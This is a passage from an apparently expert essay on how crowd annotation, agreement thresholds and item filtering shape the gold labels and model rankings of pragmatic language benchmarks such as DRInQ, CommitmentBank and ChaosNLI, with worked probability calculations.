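As a check, Jha repeatedly resampled the real comparisons and found that the two pools' rankings differed in 28% of the resamples, which matches the prediction in the six-model row. This match is less reassuring than it looks because the real gaps were uneven, at 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. One pair had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of any displacement on the board must be at least 38%, and putting the real gaps into the same formula gives about 60%. Resampling the items also measures something somewhat different, since it keeps the same annotators' votes and varies which comparisons count.

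The probabilities of 0.28 and 0.86 are therefore rough estimates for evenly spaced boards, based on the behaviour of only six models, but the general argument still holds. An unchanged order among a few well-separated models is weak evidence about the order on a crowded board, and Jha notes that real boards tend to be more tightly bunched than the calculation assumes. Nor does an unchanged order show that individual labels are correct, which matters to anyone who studies particular errors or uses the items for training.

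Jha tested three language models as judges of the MultiPref answers. All three matched the crowd's labels more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. An automatic judge's measured agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which annotators labelled the data.

### Screening out careless workers and dissenters

Dataset builders use attention checks to try to remove annotators who click without reading. These checks give an instruction that needs no interpretation, such as "please reply yes to this question", so they don't penalise people with an unusual sense of irony. Frenda and colleagues used these checks in EPIC and required annotators to answer at least half of them correctly.

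The check was also a weak filter. Each new question had a 1% chance of being a check, so an annotator would see about two over 200 exchanges, and roughly one annotator in eight would see none. Someone who saw two checks and clicked at random would have a 75% chance of passing. Only two of the 76 people hired failed, and Frenda and colleagues acknowledge that some careless votes may have gone undetected.

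More attention checks would catch more inattentive annotators, but they could also change how the other annotators read. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites evidence that attention checks make people deliberate more, although other research found no effect on answers to rating scales. Extra deliberation could matter if a benchmark is meant to capture how a remark strikes an ordinary listener, because someone watching for trick questions may start to find hidden meanings in plain remarks.

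A stricter method is to compare each recruit's answers with a key. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did this for a task in which crowd workers assigned topics to quotations about vaccination. The four test questions came from examples with very high agreement in an earlier round. This is reasonable when the answers are obvious, as when a quotation from a speaker who urged her children to vaccinate their kids belongs under "Family & Friends". When the meaning is implied, the same procedure can become circular, because researchers admit annotators who agree with the majority and then cite their agreement as evidence that the majority reading is correct.

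Suppose 100 people apply to label a benchmark of indirect remarks. Seventy usually hear a question like "Don't you feel cold?" as a request, 20 usually hear it as concern, and 10 click at random. The screening test has ten two-option questions, and applicants need eight correct answers to pass. Five questions are so plain that every careful reader agrees on the answer, and five are indirect remarks for which the correct answer in the key is "request".

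| Type of recruit | Applied | Typical score | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears a request | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Hears concern | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 10 | 5 | 0 or 1 |

The 20 people who hear the remark as concern read every question carefully and answered consistently, yet their scores look like those of people who read nothing. Before the test, each vote from this pool had a 75% chance of being "request", so five votes would favour that reading by at least four to one about 63% of the time. After the test, they would almost always do so. The builder can now report near-perfect agreement, although the remark is no clearer than before.

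Dropping annotators after the work is done because they often disagree with the majority has the same effect. In EPIC, such a rule would tend to remove more Indian annotators than Irish ones, and the majority would then move further from the Indian reading. An answer key written by an expert doesn't solve the problem if the expert is mistaken. A test based on the dataset that Korde and Resnik criticised would penalise anyone who denied that "We're still shopping around" means a school has been found.

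Builders can reduce the circularity by testing recruits on facts that the scene states outright. They can ask "Who is sitting next to the window?" to identify annotators who didn't read about the house guest and the draft, without penalising those who hear concern in the remark. If builders do test interpretation, they can at least publish how many recruits failed and what those recruits answered.

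### Pay and the number of items per person

Pay may affect both who takes part and how carefully they read. Frenda and colleagues paid an average of £12.66 an hour, and Casola and colleagues aimed for about £9. Neither varied the rate to see whether the labels changed, so any effect on readings of irony is conjecture. A low fixed fee per batch probably encourages annotators to hurry and makes them more likely to settle for the literal meaning.

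The more items each person rates, the more that person's habits influence the dataset. In the competition that used MultiPICo, the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus had 872 annotators with about 37 ratings each, and MultiPICo had 506 with about 186 each. A third dataset, on whether two questions are paraphrases, had 2,000 ratings from only four people, who each rated all 500 items. If one of them has an unusual idea of what counts as a paraphrase, a quarter of the ratings will reflect it.

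Giving each annotator fewer items brings in more annotators but makes each one harder to judge. Brglez and Vintar sent 50 randomly chosen questions to each volunteer and received 57 complete sets. On questions where the speaker expresses something obscurely, the average score was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between volunteers. Each volunteer saw only about ten such questions, so the scores of equally able volunteers would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 by chance alone. Excluding the lowest scorers would therefore mostly remove volunteers who scored low by chance.

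### Annotators who answer with language models

A claim of human consensus assumes that separate people read the item and voted. This is no longer a safe assumption on crowdsourcing platforms, although the risk varies greatly between them.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents, programs that can complete a whole survey on their own. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several commercial agents, and kept the five that best told the people from the agents. One test checks for unnatural typing, and others use instructions in transparent text that a program can read but a person can't see. Of the people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, as did all of the agents given simple instructions.

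On seven online platforms, the share of responses that failed at least one test ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The other five fell between 8.6% and 19.6%. Some of the failures may come from people who looked up or pasted answers. Zhang and colleagues also note that their tests may miss people who only consult a language model. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

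Prolific's own researchers arrived at lower figures. They judged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses across 12 platforms to be AI-generated, though the figure for Mechanical Turk was about 16%, according to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026). The lead author told Retraction Watch that, in a trial, their detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). Prolific has a commercial interest in the result, but both studies found the problem to be much more common on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many existing datasets rely on it.

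People who paste questions into a chatbot are a separate problem. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded copying, pasting and typing during surveys in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model for written answers. Both groups received the same pay and had previous approval rates above 98%, so decent pay and a good record were not enough to prevent it. In another group of 50 Prolific workers, who agreed not to use AI, none were suspected, compared with four of 50 in the first group. The groups were too small to show that the request made the difference.

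Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed came from language models, and about one in seven of those 44 had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment.

These studies concern surveys and written answers, while most pragmatic benchmarks ask annotators to click an option. Xu and Malkin don't know whether the participants they suspected of using chatbots also used them for the multiple-choice questions. Only 67.4% of these participants passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. All the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered the check correctly, so many of the suspected users were probably clicking carelessly by themselves.

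Random clicking usually lowers agreement between annotators, which makes a clear item look contested. Annotators who take their votes from a model can raise agreement and hide real disagreement about an item, because several who consult the same model are likely to receive the same reading. The written answers that Xu and Malkin suspected of coming from models were noticeably more alike than the rest.

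Suppose 60% of human readers prefer one interpretation of a remark, and a popular chatbot always chooses it. Five independent human votes would give that interpretation at least four votes about 34% of the time. If two of the five annotators submit the chatbot's answer instead of their own, the chance rises to about 65%. The item is much more likely to meet a four-of-five rule like DRInQ's, even though only three people have judged it. A language model that later takes the test may also be marked correct for agreeing with another language model.

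A builder who collects only clicks has little chance of noticing this, because the most effective test that Zhang and colleagues found depends on how people type. Asking annotators to type a sentence explaining their choice would make that test possible and give the builder a stated reason for each vote.

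## Setting the number of votes and the agreement threshold

A benchmark builder has to choose how many annotators will vote on each item and how many must agree before their reading becomes the gold label. Most builders settle for three to five votes because every vote costs money. With so few votes, an item that divides the population can easily look clear, and a clear item can look contested.

### Rules in use

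The most lenient common rule is a simple majority of three. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of sarcasm in Yoruba, a text counts as sarcastic if at least two of three annotators call it so. Three votes on two labels always produce a majority, so this rule never drops a text. A 2–1 split gives the same label as a unanimous vote, although the dataset also records the share of annotators who voted sarcastic for each text.

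Requiring unanimity instead of a majority can shrink a dataset considerably. For *Mawqif-XT* (2026), three annotators judged whether the writer of each Arabic tweet was for a topic, against it or neither. At least two of them agreed on 95.6% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 63.0%. Requiring unanimity would therefore remove over a third of the tweets, compared with about one in twenty under a majority rule. About two-thirds of the disagreements were over whether the writer had taken a clear position, so the lost tweets would probably include many of the mild or indirect ones.

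*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) required all three annotators to agree. The benchmark tests whether a chatbot that remembers a user's preferences ignores them when they are inappropriate, for example by leaving jokes out of a letter to a tax official. The annotators were unanimous on 94.3% of the candidate preferences, and the rest were removed. Agreement was very high, but the annotators were also authors on the paper, and the team had already reduced 49 scenarios to 39 by cutting cases that people might reasonably judge differently, such as a negotiation with an ex-partner.

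The same rule removed half of another dataset. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, had the language model GPT-4o write 1,298 items, each with two possible replies to a remark and an explanation of why a speaker might prefer each one. Three of the authors, all with undergraduate training in pragmatics, checked every item, and only the 650 that all three approved were kept. Losing half the items doesn't require much disagreement, because if each reviewer had independently approved 79% of them, all three would have approved about half.

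Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the number of annotators grows. If 90% of a population share a reading, three annotators will all choose it 73% of the time, five will 59% of the time, and ten only 35% of the time. *SIV-Bench* (2025), a benchmark about videos of social interaction, keeps only questions on which every assigned annotator agreed. Under such a rule, a builder who pays for more votes per item keeps fewer items, including fewer good ones.

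### The 80% cut in CommitmentBank

A percentage threshold avoids this problem. An influential example from 2019 involves CommitmentBank, a collection of 1,200 short passages from news, fiction and conversation. Each passage contains a clause that the speaker may or may not believe, such as "the cat was well" in "She did not hope the cat was well." At least eight annotators rated how committed the speaker was to the clause, from −3 (certain it is false) through 0 (not certain either way) to +3 (certain it is true).

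Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, turned these ratings into three labels. They labelled an item "entailment" if at least 80% of its ratings were between 1 and 3, "contradiction" if at least 80% were between −3 and −1, and "neutral" if at least 80% were 0. They discarded the rest, leaving 556 items, or 46% of the collection. These items became one of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a widely used test of language understanding (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

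Discarding items was better than averaging the ratings. In one passage, eight annotators judged whether a character called Carolyn had borrowed a book. Their ratings were 3, 3, 3, 2, 0, −3, −3 and −3. The mean of 0.25 would suggest a neutral label, but only one annotator gave a neutral rating.

The rule could require more than 80% agreement, because annotators come in whole numbers. An item with eight ratings needed seven in the same range (87.5%), since six would be only 75%, whereas an item with ten ratings needed eight. The exact wording of the rule matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues describe the cut as agreement "above 80%", while Jiang and de Marneffe write "at least 80%". Eight votes out of ten, or four out of five, would satisfy the second description but not the first.

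In *Identifying inherent disagreement in natural language inference*, Zhang and de Marneffe (2021) called the rule "a bit too stringent". One of their examples is a passage in which a man shakes his head, "which might have meant he didn't know". Six of eight annotators gave 0 to the claim that he didn't know, one gave 1 and one gave −2, so the item failed. Zhang and de Marneffe also accepted items whose ratings lay close together around a suitable average. This recovered 59 items, 48 of them neutral.

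The agreement threshold had disproportionately removed neutral items, at least partly because a neutral rating had to be exactly 0 while each of the other labels covered three points on the scale. Only 37 of the 556 remaining items were neutral, and 16 were in the test set of 250. Wang and colleagues reported an F-score that gives the three labels equal weight, so a third of it depended on those 16 items.

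### How DRInQ arrived at 819 items

DRInQ, which Arai and Ren published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, requires 80% agreement among five votes. Most of its items come from a language model. Arai and Ren picked 30 everyday questions by hand and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. For each question they obtained a default reading, which is what the question would convey without context. The default reading of "Have you done your homework?" is that the speaker wants to know whether the homework is done.

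Arai and Ren then listed 23 things a speaker might do with a question, such as request, warn, insult or apologise. For each question, they ranked these intents by how far their meaning was from the default reading, using a standard measure of text similarity. GPT-4o wrote three scenes for each chosen intent, along with the comment the question would imply in each scene. It turned the homework question into a scolding by describing a stern father addressing a daughter who is playing video games, and into an admission by describing a panicked student asking her classmates. The model could also decline, as it did when asked for a scene in which the homework question makes a promise. Arai and Ren discarded scenes in which the implied comment was too close to the default reading.

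Each scene became an item with five options: the comment written for that scene, the default reading, and three comments written for other scenes with the same question. In the father's scene, a reader might choose between an order to stop playing, a plain enquiry, and the student's admission. This design makes the wrong options relevant to the question but doesn't guarantee that the scene rules them out, so the vote is used to check that it does.

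Arai and Ren recruited 62 screened annotators through Prolific. Their average age was 45, and 54 of them (87%) lived in the United States, so the consensus readings are mostly American. They kept an item if at least four of its five annotators chose the same option, which left 819 items. That option became the gold label even if GPT-4o had written the scene to convey something else.

The paper gives a figure of about 81% for two different things. In the description of the vote, 81% is how often the consensus reading matched the comment GPT-4o had written for the scene, before Arai and Ren weighted the dataset towards difficult items. In the discussion of limitations, 80.8% is the share of items that reached the four-of-five threshold. The first figure measures whether the scenes conveyed what they were supposed to, while the second measures only agreement among annotators, who can all choose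 a reading that differs from GPT-4o's comment.

The two figures could be similar by coincidence. A pass rate of 80.8% is plausible, since we would expect about that rate if 84% of readers shared the most popular reading of every item. But the figure appears in a passage about whether the generated comments can serve as correct answers, where the rate of agreement with those comments would fit better. Arai and Ren may have described one result in two ways. If 80.8% is the pass rate, the annotators judged about 1,014 items and the filter removed about 195. If it is the rate of agreement with the generated comments, the paper doesn't give the pass rate, so we can't tell from it how much the filter removed.

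The consensus matched the generated comment on only 67% of items in the final dataset, because the dataset was weighted towards difficult cases. On the remaining items, roughly 270, the annotators' consensus went against the scene's design. The match rate was highest for rhetorical remarks and insults, at nearly 90%, and lower for indirect offers and requests.

### What a threshold lets through

We can calculate what a four-of-five rule does to an item if we know how the whole population would vote. Suppose that a share *p* of the population prefers a certain reading, and that five annotators are an independent random sample. The probability that at least four of them choose it is

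P(at least 4 of 5) = 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>5</sup>

The first term covers a single dissenter, who could be any of the five annotators, and the second covers unanimity. Two readings can't both receive four of five votes, so the chance of keeping the item is the sum of this expression over all the readings.

If annotators click at random between two options, each option has *p* = 0.5, and the item meets the agreement threshold 2 × 6/32 = 37.5% of the time. With five options, each has *p* = 0.2, and the item meets the threshold only 3.4% of the time. Five options therefore protect a benchmark well against panels of careless annotators, but less well against real ambiguity, because readers torn between two interpretations will ignore the other three options and vote as if there were only two.

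If the population splits 60 to 40 between two readings, the more popular one reaches four votes 33.7% of the time and the less popular one 8.7% of the time. The rule therefore keeps the item in 42.4% of cases, and in about a fifth of those the gold label is the minority's reading. These labels are errors, since a larger sample from the same pool would overturn them. The table compares four rules. Each cell gives the share of items the rule keeps and, in brackets, the share of those whose gold label is the minority reading.

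| Population split | Two of three | Three of three | Four of five | Eight of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 100% (–) | 25% (–) | 38% (–) | 11% (–) |
| 60 to 40 | 100% (35%) | 28% (23%) | 42% (21%) | 18% (7%) |
| 70 to 30 | 100% (22%) | 37% (7%) | 56% (6%) | 38% (0.4%) |
| 80 to 20 | 100% (10%) | 52% (1.5%) | 74% (0.9%) | 68% (0.01%) |
| 90 to 10 | 100% (3%) | 73% (0.1%) | 92% (0.05%) | 93% (under 0.01%) |

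Requiring four of five votes to agree is better than requiring three of three at every uneven split in the table, because it keeps more items and a smaller share of them have the wrong label. A unanimous 3–0 vote is no stronger evidence than a 4–1 vote, since both are leads of three. If a share *p* of annotators favour the more popular reading, a lead of *m* votes gives odds of (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*m*</sup> to one that the label matches that reading. For a 60–40 split, the odds are about 3.4 to one with a lead of three and 7.6 to one with a 5–0 vote. The four-of-five rule accepts 5–0 votes as well as 4–1 votes, so its labels are slightly more reliable on average.

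A panel of five can also tolerate one careless vote. Suppose that every attentive reader would choose the same answer to a five-option item, but one annotator clicks at random. The item is certain to pass a four-of-five rule, but it has only a one-in-five chance of passing a three-of-three rule. If two of the five annotators click at random, the item passes only if at least one of them picks the shared answer by luck, which happens 36% of the time.

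Eight of ten is the same 80% threshold as four of five, but it separates clear items from contested ones much better. It keeps about the same share of 90–10 items but less than half as many 60–40 items, so a percentage threshold means little unless the builder also states the number of votes.

In all of these cases, the dissenters choose the same second reading. If the 40% who reject the popular reading instead split evenly among four others, each gets 10% support. The four-of-five rule then keeps 34% of such items, and about one in 200 of the kept items has the wrong label. Items with one strong competing reading are therefore the main concern, and readers could identify them if the builder published the vote distribution.

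Agreement in real data is often at a level where chance affects whether an item passes the threshold. In the experiment with 51 annotators described earlier, about 72% chose the most popular interpretation of the *Implicature in Interaction* study's median prompt. An item with that level of support would get at least four of five votes about 57% of the time. If two builders with the same pool and the same rule each collected five votes on it, they would disagree about whether to keep it nearly half the time.

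### What four votes out of five reveal

A builder who looks at a 4–1 vote doesn't know how the population would split, and has to reason backwards from the votes. Bayes' rule does this by combining the votes with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible split was before anyone voted. The simplest prior for a two-option item is uniform, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After four votes for a reading and one against, the probability density of *p* is 30*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*), and the chance that more than 80% of the population share the reading is

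P(*p* > 0.8) = 1 − (6 × 0.8<sup>5</sup> − 5 × 0.8<sup>6</sup>) = 0.34

So although 80% of the panel agreed, there is only about a one-in-three chance that over 80% of the population would. The vote is better evidence of which reading is more popular, but there is still an 11% chance that most people prefer the other. The same calculation gives the following chances for other results.

| Vote | Expected share of the population | Chance that most people agree | Chance that over 80% agree |
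|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 60% | 69% | 18% |
| 3 of 3 | 80% | 94% | 59% |
| 4 of 5 | 71% | 89% | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 86% | 98% | 74% |

On this measure a 3–0 vote is better evidence than a 4–1 vote. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, because the two votes are equally good evidence if we already know how uneven the split is. When we don't know, the dissenting vote suggests that the split may be fairly close. The four-of-five rule still does well overall because many of the items it keeps are unanimous. Under a uniform prior, half of them would be, and the chance that over 80% of people agree would average 54% across all the kept items.

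With only five votes, these figures depend substantially on the prior. A uniform prior is pessimistic for a builder who has worked hard to write clear scenes. If earlier experience suggests that about 80% of people agree on a typical item, and the builder gives that experience the weight of ten votes, the chance of over 80% agreement after a 4–1 result rises to 55%. A prior under which every division of the population among five options is equally likely gives only 2%, but using it means assuming that most scenes have no clear reading, which would be odd for a benchmark whose writers designed them to have one.

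With a uniform prior, a 4–1 vote gives a 95% chance that the true share of people who agree is between 36% and 96%. If 80 of 100 people agree, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

### A hundred votes per item

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 votes on each of 4,645 existing items. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, draws on three tests of everyday inference. In SNLI and MNLI, annotators read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. In αNLI, they read the beginning and end of a story and choose the likelier of two explanations for what happened in between.

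The new votes could not be checked by looking for agreement, since disagreement was what Nie and colleagues wanted to measure.

Workers were tested on separate items where more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test for the SNLI and MNLI tasks.

The table shows how often the most popular answer among 100 votes differed from the original gold label. The last column comes from a smaller check in which a separate group cast another 100 votes on each of 200 items from each source.

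| Source | Items | Original votes behind the label | Label changed | Second 100 votes agreed with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 3 of 5 | 25.0% | 94% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 3 of 5 | 31.8% | 86% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% | 97% |

Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. A four-of-five rule would have discarded these items, so the results support discarding them but don't show how often a 4–1 label is wrong. The rates are close to the earlier calculation, in which a 3–2 vote between two options, with a uniform prior, leaves a 34% chance that most people prefer the other reading. If all the labels that Nie and colleagues didn't recheck were right, the changes affect 3.8% of SNLI labels and 5.1% of MNLI labels across the full sets of about 10,000 items each.

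Some of the changes were large. One SNLI text describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, paired with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called the statement definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither", presumably because people also wear headphones in silence. If only 7% of a population consider the statement correct, three or more of five annotators will do so in about one panel in 325. A few such majorities are likely to occur by chance among 10,000 items, but the new annotators had also passed a different screening test, so the change may partly reflect a different pool of annotators.

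In other cases, more votes only confirmed that people were divided. Another SNLI text describes someone gliding with a huge parachute, and annotators had to say whether the person was "falling to safety". The original vote was 3–2, and the new vote was 50–50. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2017) gives another example, from a set of 180 SNLI items with 1,000 votes each. When asked whether a welder fixing a beam in place was working on a building, 48.6% said definitely yes and 50.1% chose "neither". If those shares were exactly right, it would take about 17,000 votes to establish with the usual 95% confidence which answer was more popular. The result would hardly matter, because so small a lead is no reason to treat the other half's answer as wrong.

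Nie and colleagues also tested language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and sorted the items by how much the 100 annotators disagreed. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where most models scored below 60%. These models are long out of date, so the percentages don't apply to current ones, but the drop has a cause that doesn't depend on the model. When people are split almost evenly, even a model that understands the text perfectly can't reliably predict which side won the vote.

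Replacing the old labels with the new ones also changed the models' scores. The largest RoBERTa model's answers stayed the same, but its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 78.7% on the SNLI items and fell from 67.4% to 63.5% on the MNLI items.

### Dividing a fixed budget of votes

Few builders can afford 100 votes per item, and for many purposes they don't need them. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined how precisely different numbers of annotators can measure an item's polarisation, and found little improvement beyond about 20. That is still four times as many as DRInQ used. With a total of 5,000 votes, a builder could collect five on each of 1,000 items or 20 on each of 250.

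Whether to collect more votes per item or more items depends on how the builder will score the models. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to study when a comparison between two models becomes statistically significant. When the score was the average distance between the model's ratings and people's ratings, extra votes on each item helped more than extra items, and even 1,000 items needed at least 25 votes each. Extra items helped more when the score was a count of the items on which each model did better. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) refined this kind of simulation to account for the same annotator usually rating many items, and it also recommended that builders seriously consider collecting more votes per item. Neither study simulated a benchmark that discards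 items below an agreement threshold, so 25 votes per item isn't a target for one like DRInQ.

A builder who does use a threshold can save votes by collecting them in two rounds. Suppose every item receives five votes, those with at least four in agreement receive five more from new annotators, and the builder keeps only the items on which at least eight of the ten votes agree. An item that splits the population 60 to 40 is then kept 15% of the time, compared with 42% after the first round alone, and the share of such items kept with the wrong label falls from 21% to 7%. An item that splits the population 90 to 10 is still kept 89% of the time. For a benchmark the size of DRInQ, the second round would require 4,095 extra votes, or 66 from each of its 62 annotators if they could divide the work so that nobody voted twice on the same item.

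## Checking what the filter kept and what it removed

A score on a filtered benchmark covers only the items that passed the filter. If DRInQ's four-of-five rule removed one item in five, a model's accuracy on the rest is only indirect evidence about the removed items. People still tend to read such scores as measuring how well a model understands implied meaning in general. To judge whether that is reasonable, they need to know what the filter removed.

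### What BenchPreS left out

Yoon and colleagues describe some of the stored preferences that BenchPreS's unanimity rule excluded. One kind involved a distinctive formatting style in formal writing, which some annotators thought made the text easier to read and others thought was out of place. The remaining cases are much more clear-cut. For example, one user likes answers written from a comedian's perspective and needs to explain a rental history to a tenant screening company. Another likes emojis and is writing to a financial advisor.

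The vote removed 5.7% of the candidate preferences, after an earlier cut had reduced the scenarios from 49 to 39. Assuming the ten dropped scenarios would have supplied preferences at the same rate as the others, the two steps removed about a quarter of the original pool. The benchmark therefore covers formal writing where the right choice is fairly obvious. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture informal or socially delicate situations, where the answer often depends on culture or personal interpretation.

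### Testing a sample of the removed items

Filtering items by vote removes some clear ones and keeps some contested ones. If 800 of 1,000 scenes would get 90% agreement from the whole population and the other 200 would split it 60 to 40, a four-of-five rule would keep about 820 scenes. The 180 it removed would include about 65 clear scenes that failed by chance, and the 820 it kept would include about 85 contested ones. The builder can't tell from five votes which scenes are clear, but could estimate what proportion of the removed scenes are by collecting 20 new votes on each scene in a random sample of them.

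Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, ran a check of this kind on a filter made of language models. They generated pairs of conversations between a customer-service agent and a user, instructing the agent to do better in one than in the other on some criterion, such as friendliness. The label for each pair was the conversation that was supposed to be better. Two language models then judged the pairs in turn, and either could reject a pair by disagreeing with its label. The researchers also showed each of 150 unfiltered pairs to three people, which let them compare the rejected labels with the accepted ones.

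| Result of filtering | Pairs | Labels that most people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the first model | 36 | 38.9% |
| Rejected by the second model | 10 | 80.0% |
| Kept | 104 | 84.6% |

The first model was useful, although it threw out 14 pairs whose labels people endorsed. The second model may have been discarding good data, because the labels on the pairs it rejected were almost as good as the labels on those it kept. Ten pairs are too few to be sure, but checking only the kept pairs would have given no reason to suspect this.

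The same project shows why the share of pairs kept should be reported with its denominator. Chang and colleagues ended up with pairs for 1,000 of their 1,125 combinations of task and criterion, or 89%. But when the filter rejected a pair, they generated a replacement, up to twice. The filter rejected 673 of the 1,673 pairs they generated in total, or 40%.

### When removed items could reverse a ranking

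The removed items can also change which of two models is better. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, sets out the arithmetic. Let *W* be the share of items that the filter removed, and let each Δ be one model's average score minus the other's:

Δ<sub>all</sub> = (1 − *W*) × Δ<sub>kept</sub> + *W* × Δ<sub>removed</sub>

This is a weighted average, so it holds for any score averaged over items, whatever the reason for removing some of them. Suppose the filter removed 19% of the items and model A leads model B by 5 points on the rest. A's lead contributes 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 points to the overall difference. To cancel it, B must lead by 4.05 / 0.19 = 21.3 points on the removed items. The table gives this break-even lead for other filters described earlier, assuming A leads by 5 points on the kept items.

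| Share removed | Example | Lead that B needs on the removed items |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | BenchPreS's unanimity rule | 83 points |
| 19% | DRInQ, if 81% is its pass rate | 21 points |
| 50% | The GPT-4o items that needed three approvals | 5 points |
| 54% | The 80% cut in CommitmentBank | 4 points |

If the filter removes half the data, a modest difference on the removed items is enough to cause a reversal, whereas a light filter would require a very large difference.

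To check whether a reversal happened, a builder needs the models' scores on the removed items, and scoring them requires labels. But a filter based on human agreement removes items precisely because no reading has enough votes to become the gold label. The builder could use the reading with the most votes instead, but it would be unreliable. If the population splits 60 to 40 on an item and five annotators vote 3–2, the leading reading is the one most people prefer only 60% of the time. On such items, a model that always chose the reading most people prefer would score about 60%, and one that always chose the other would score about 40%. Even this extreme contrast gives a gap of only 20 points, slightly less than B needs in the DRInQ example. For B to overtake A, some of the removed items would need a clearer majority than 60 to 40, or A would have to choose readings that hardly any annotator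 chose.

A moderate filter like DRInQ's is therefore more likely to change the models' scores than their ranking. A model that scores 90% on the kept items and 55% on the removed 19% would score about 83% on the whole set.

The closest case in Li's paper to filtering by human agreement is SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming tasks that human reviewers selected from 1,699. Of 276 pairs of AI systems, two ranked in a different order on the selected tasks than on the full set. Random selections of the same size usually reversed between zero and six pairs. Li found no statistically established reversal. The reviewers were checking whether the tasks were valid, though, so this is weak evidence about the effect of removing remarks with several defensible meanings.

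### DRInQ's hard subset

Builders also select items by how models answer them. Arai and Ren tested models on a fixed subset of 400 hard items, chosen partly for low agreement between annotators and models. In one part of the data, the intended meaning of the comment GPT-4o wrote for the scene matched the annotators' consensus on only 27% of items, compared with 94% in the rest. A model that always recovered the intended meaning would be marked wrong on nearly three-quarters of the items in that part.

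Selection of this kind lowers scores by design. Suppose a model answers 82% of DRInQ's 819 items correctly and gets about 147 wrong. If a builder puts all 147 into a subset of 400, the model's same answers score about 63% there. The lower score depends on how the builder chose the items as much as on how well the model reads them. A score on the hard subset can help to compare models or study their mistakes, but it does not estimate how often a model misunderstands an ordinary question.

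Arai and Ren give the top score as 76% in their introduction, but their results table gives 67%, for a different model. The difference is probably not due to chance, since the margin of error for a score of 67% on 400 items is about five points either way. The 76% is not the top score on the full annotated dataset either, because GPT-4o reached 82% there. It is unclear where the 76% comes from, so 67% is the safer figure to cite for the hard subset.

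The models, which include GPT-5, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, all date from 2024 and 2025, so neither score shows how well current models would do. The smaller models also scored much higher when Arai and Ren included more guidance in the instructions on how to interpret the questions. On the full dataset, GPT-5 Nano improved from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini from 71% to 81%.

Choosing items that models get wrong can also bring back some of the ambiguity that the four-of-five rule was supposed to remove. In one DRInQ item, a parent with a "sheepish" expression repeats a request. Annotators thought the parent felt awkward about asking again, while the model inferred regret over an earlier decision. Arai and Ren regard answers like this as possible but too dependent on one detail. That may be right, but sheepishness fits regret too, and a larger group of annotators might have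 disagreed about the item.

Other evidence suggests that people and models tend to have trouble with the same texts. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and so did 13 language models. The models' agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend using disagreement between models to find ambiguous texts for people to review. A builder who uses a similar signal to find hard items will also find ambiguous ones.

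Selecting the items a model fails also concentrates label errors. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have the wrong gold label, and a model chooses the reading most people prefer 90% of the time. It loses points on 98 of the 980 correctly labelled items and on about 18 of the 20 mislabelled ones, so label errors make up 2% of the benchmark but 16% of the model's apparent failures. If the model chose the popular reading 98% of the time, half of its apparent failures would be label errors. A builder who selects items this way should therefore collect new votes on them before treating them as a harder test.

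### The penalty for helping to choose the items

A model whose answers help select the items is also at a disadvantage against models that played no part in the selection. Li proves this for benchmarks that keep an item only if few enough models in a panel solve it. A panel member's answer changes the outcome only when the other members' answers put the item right at the threshold. The benchmark then keeps the item only if that member fails it.

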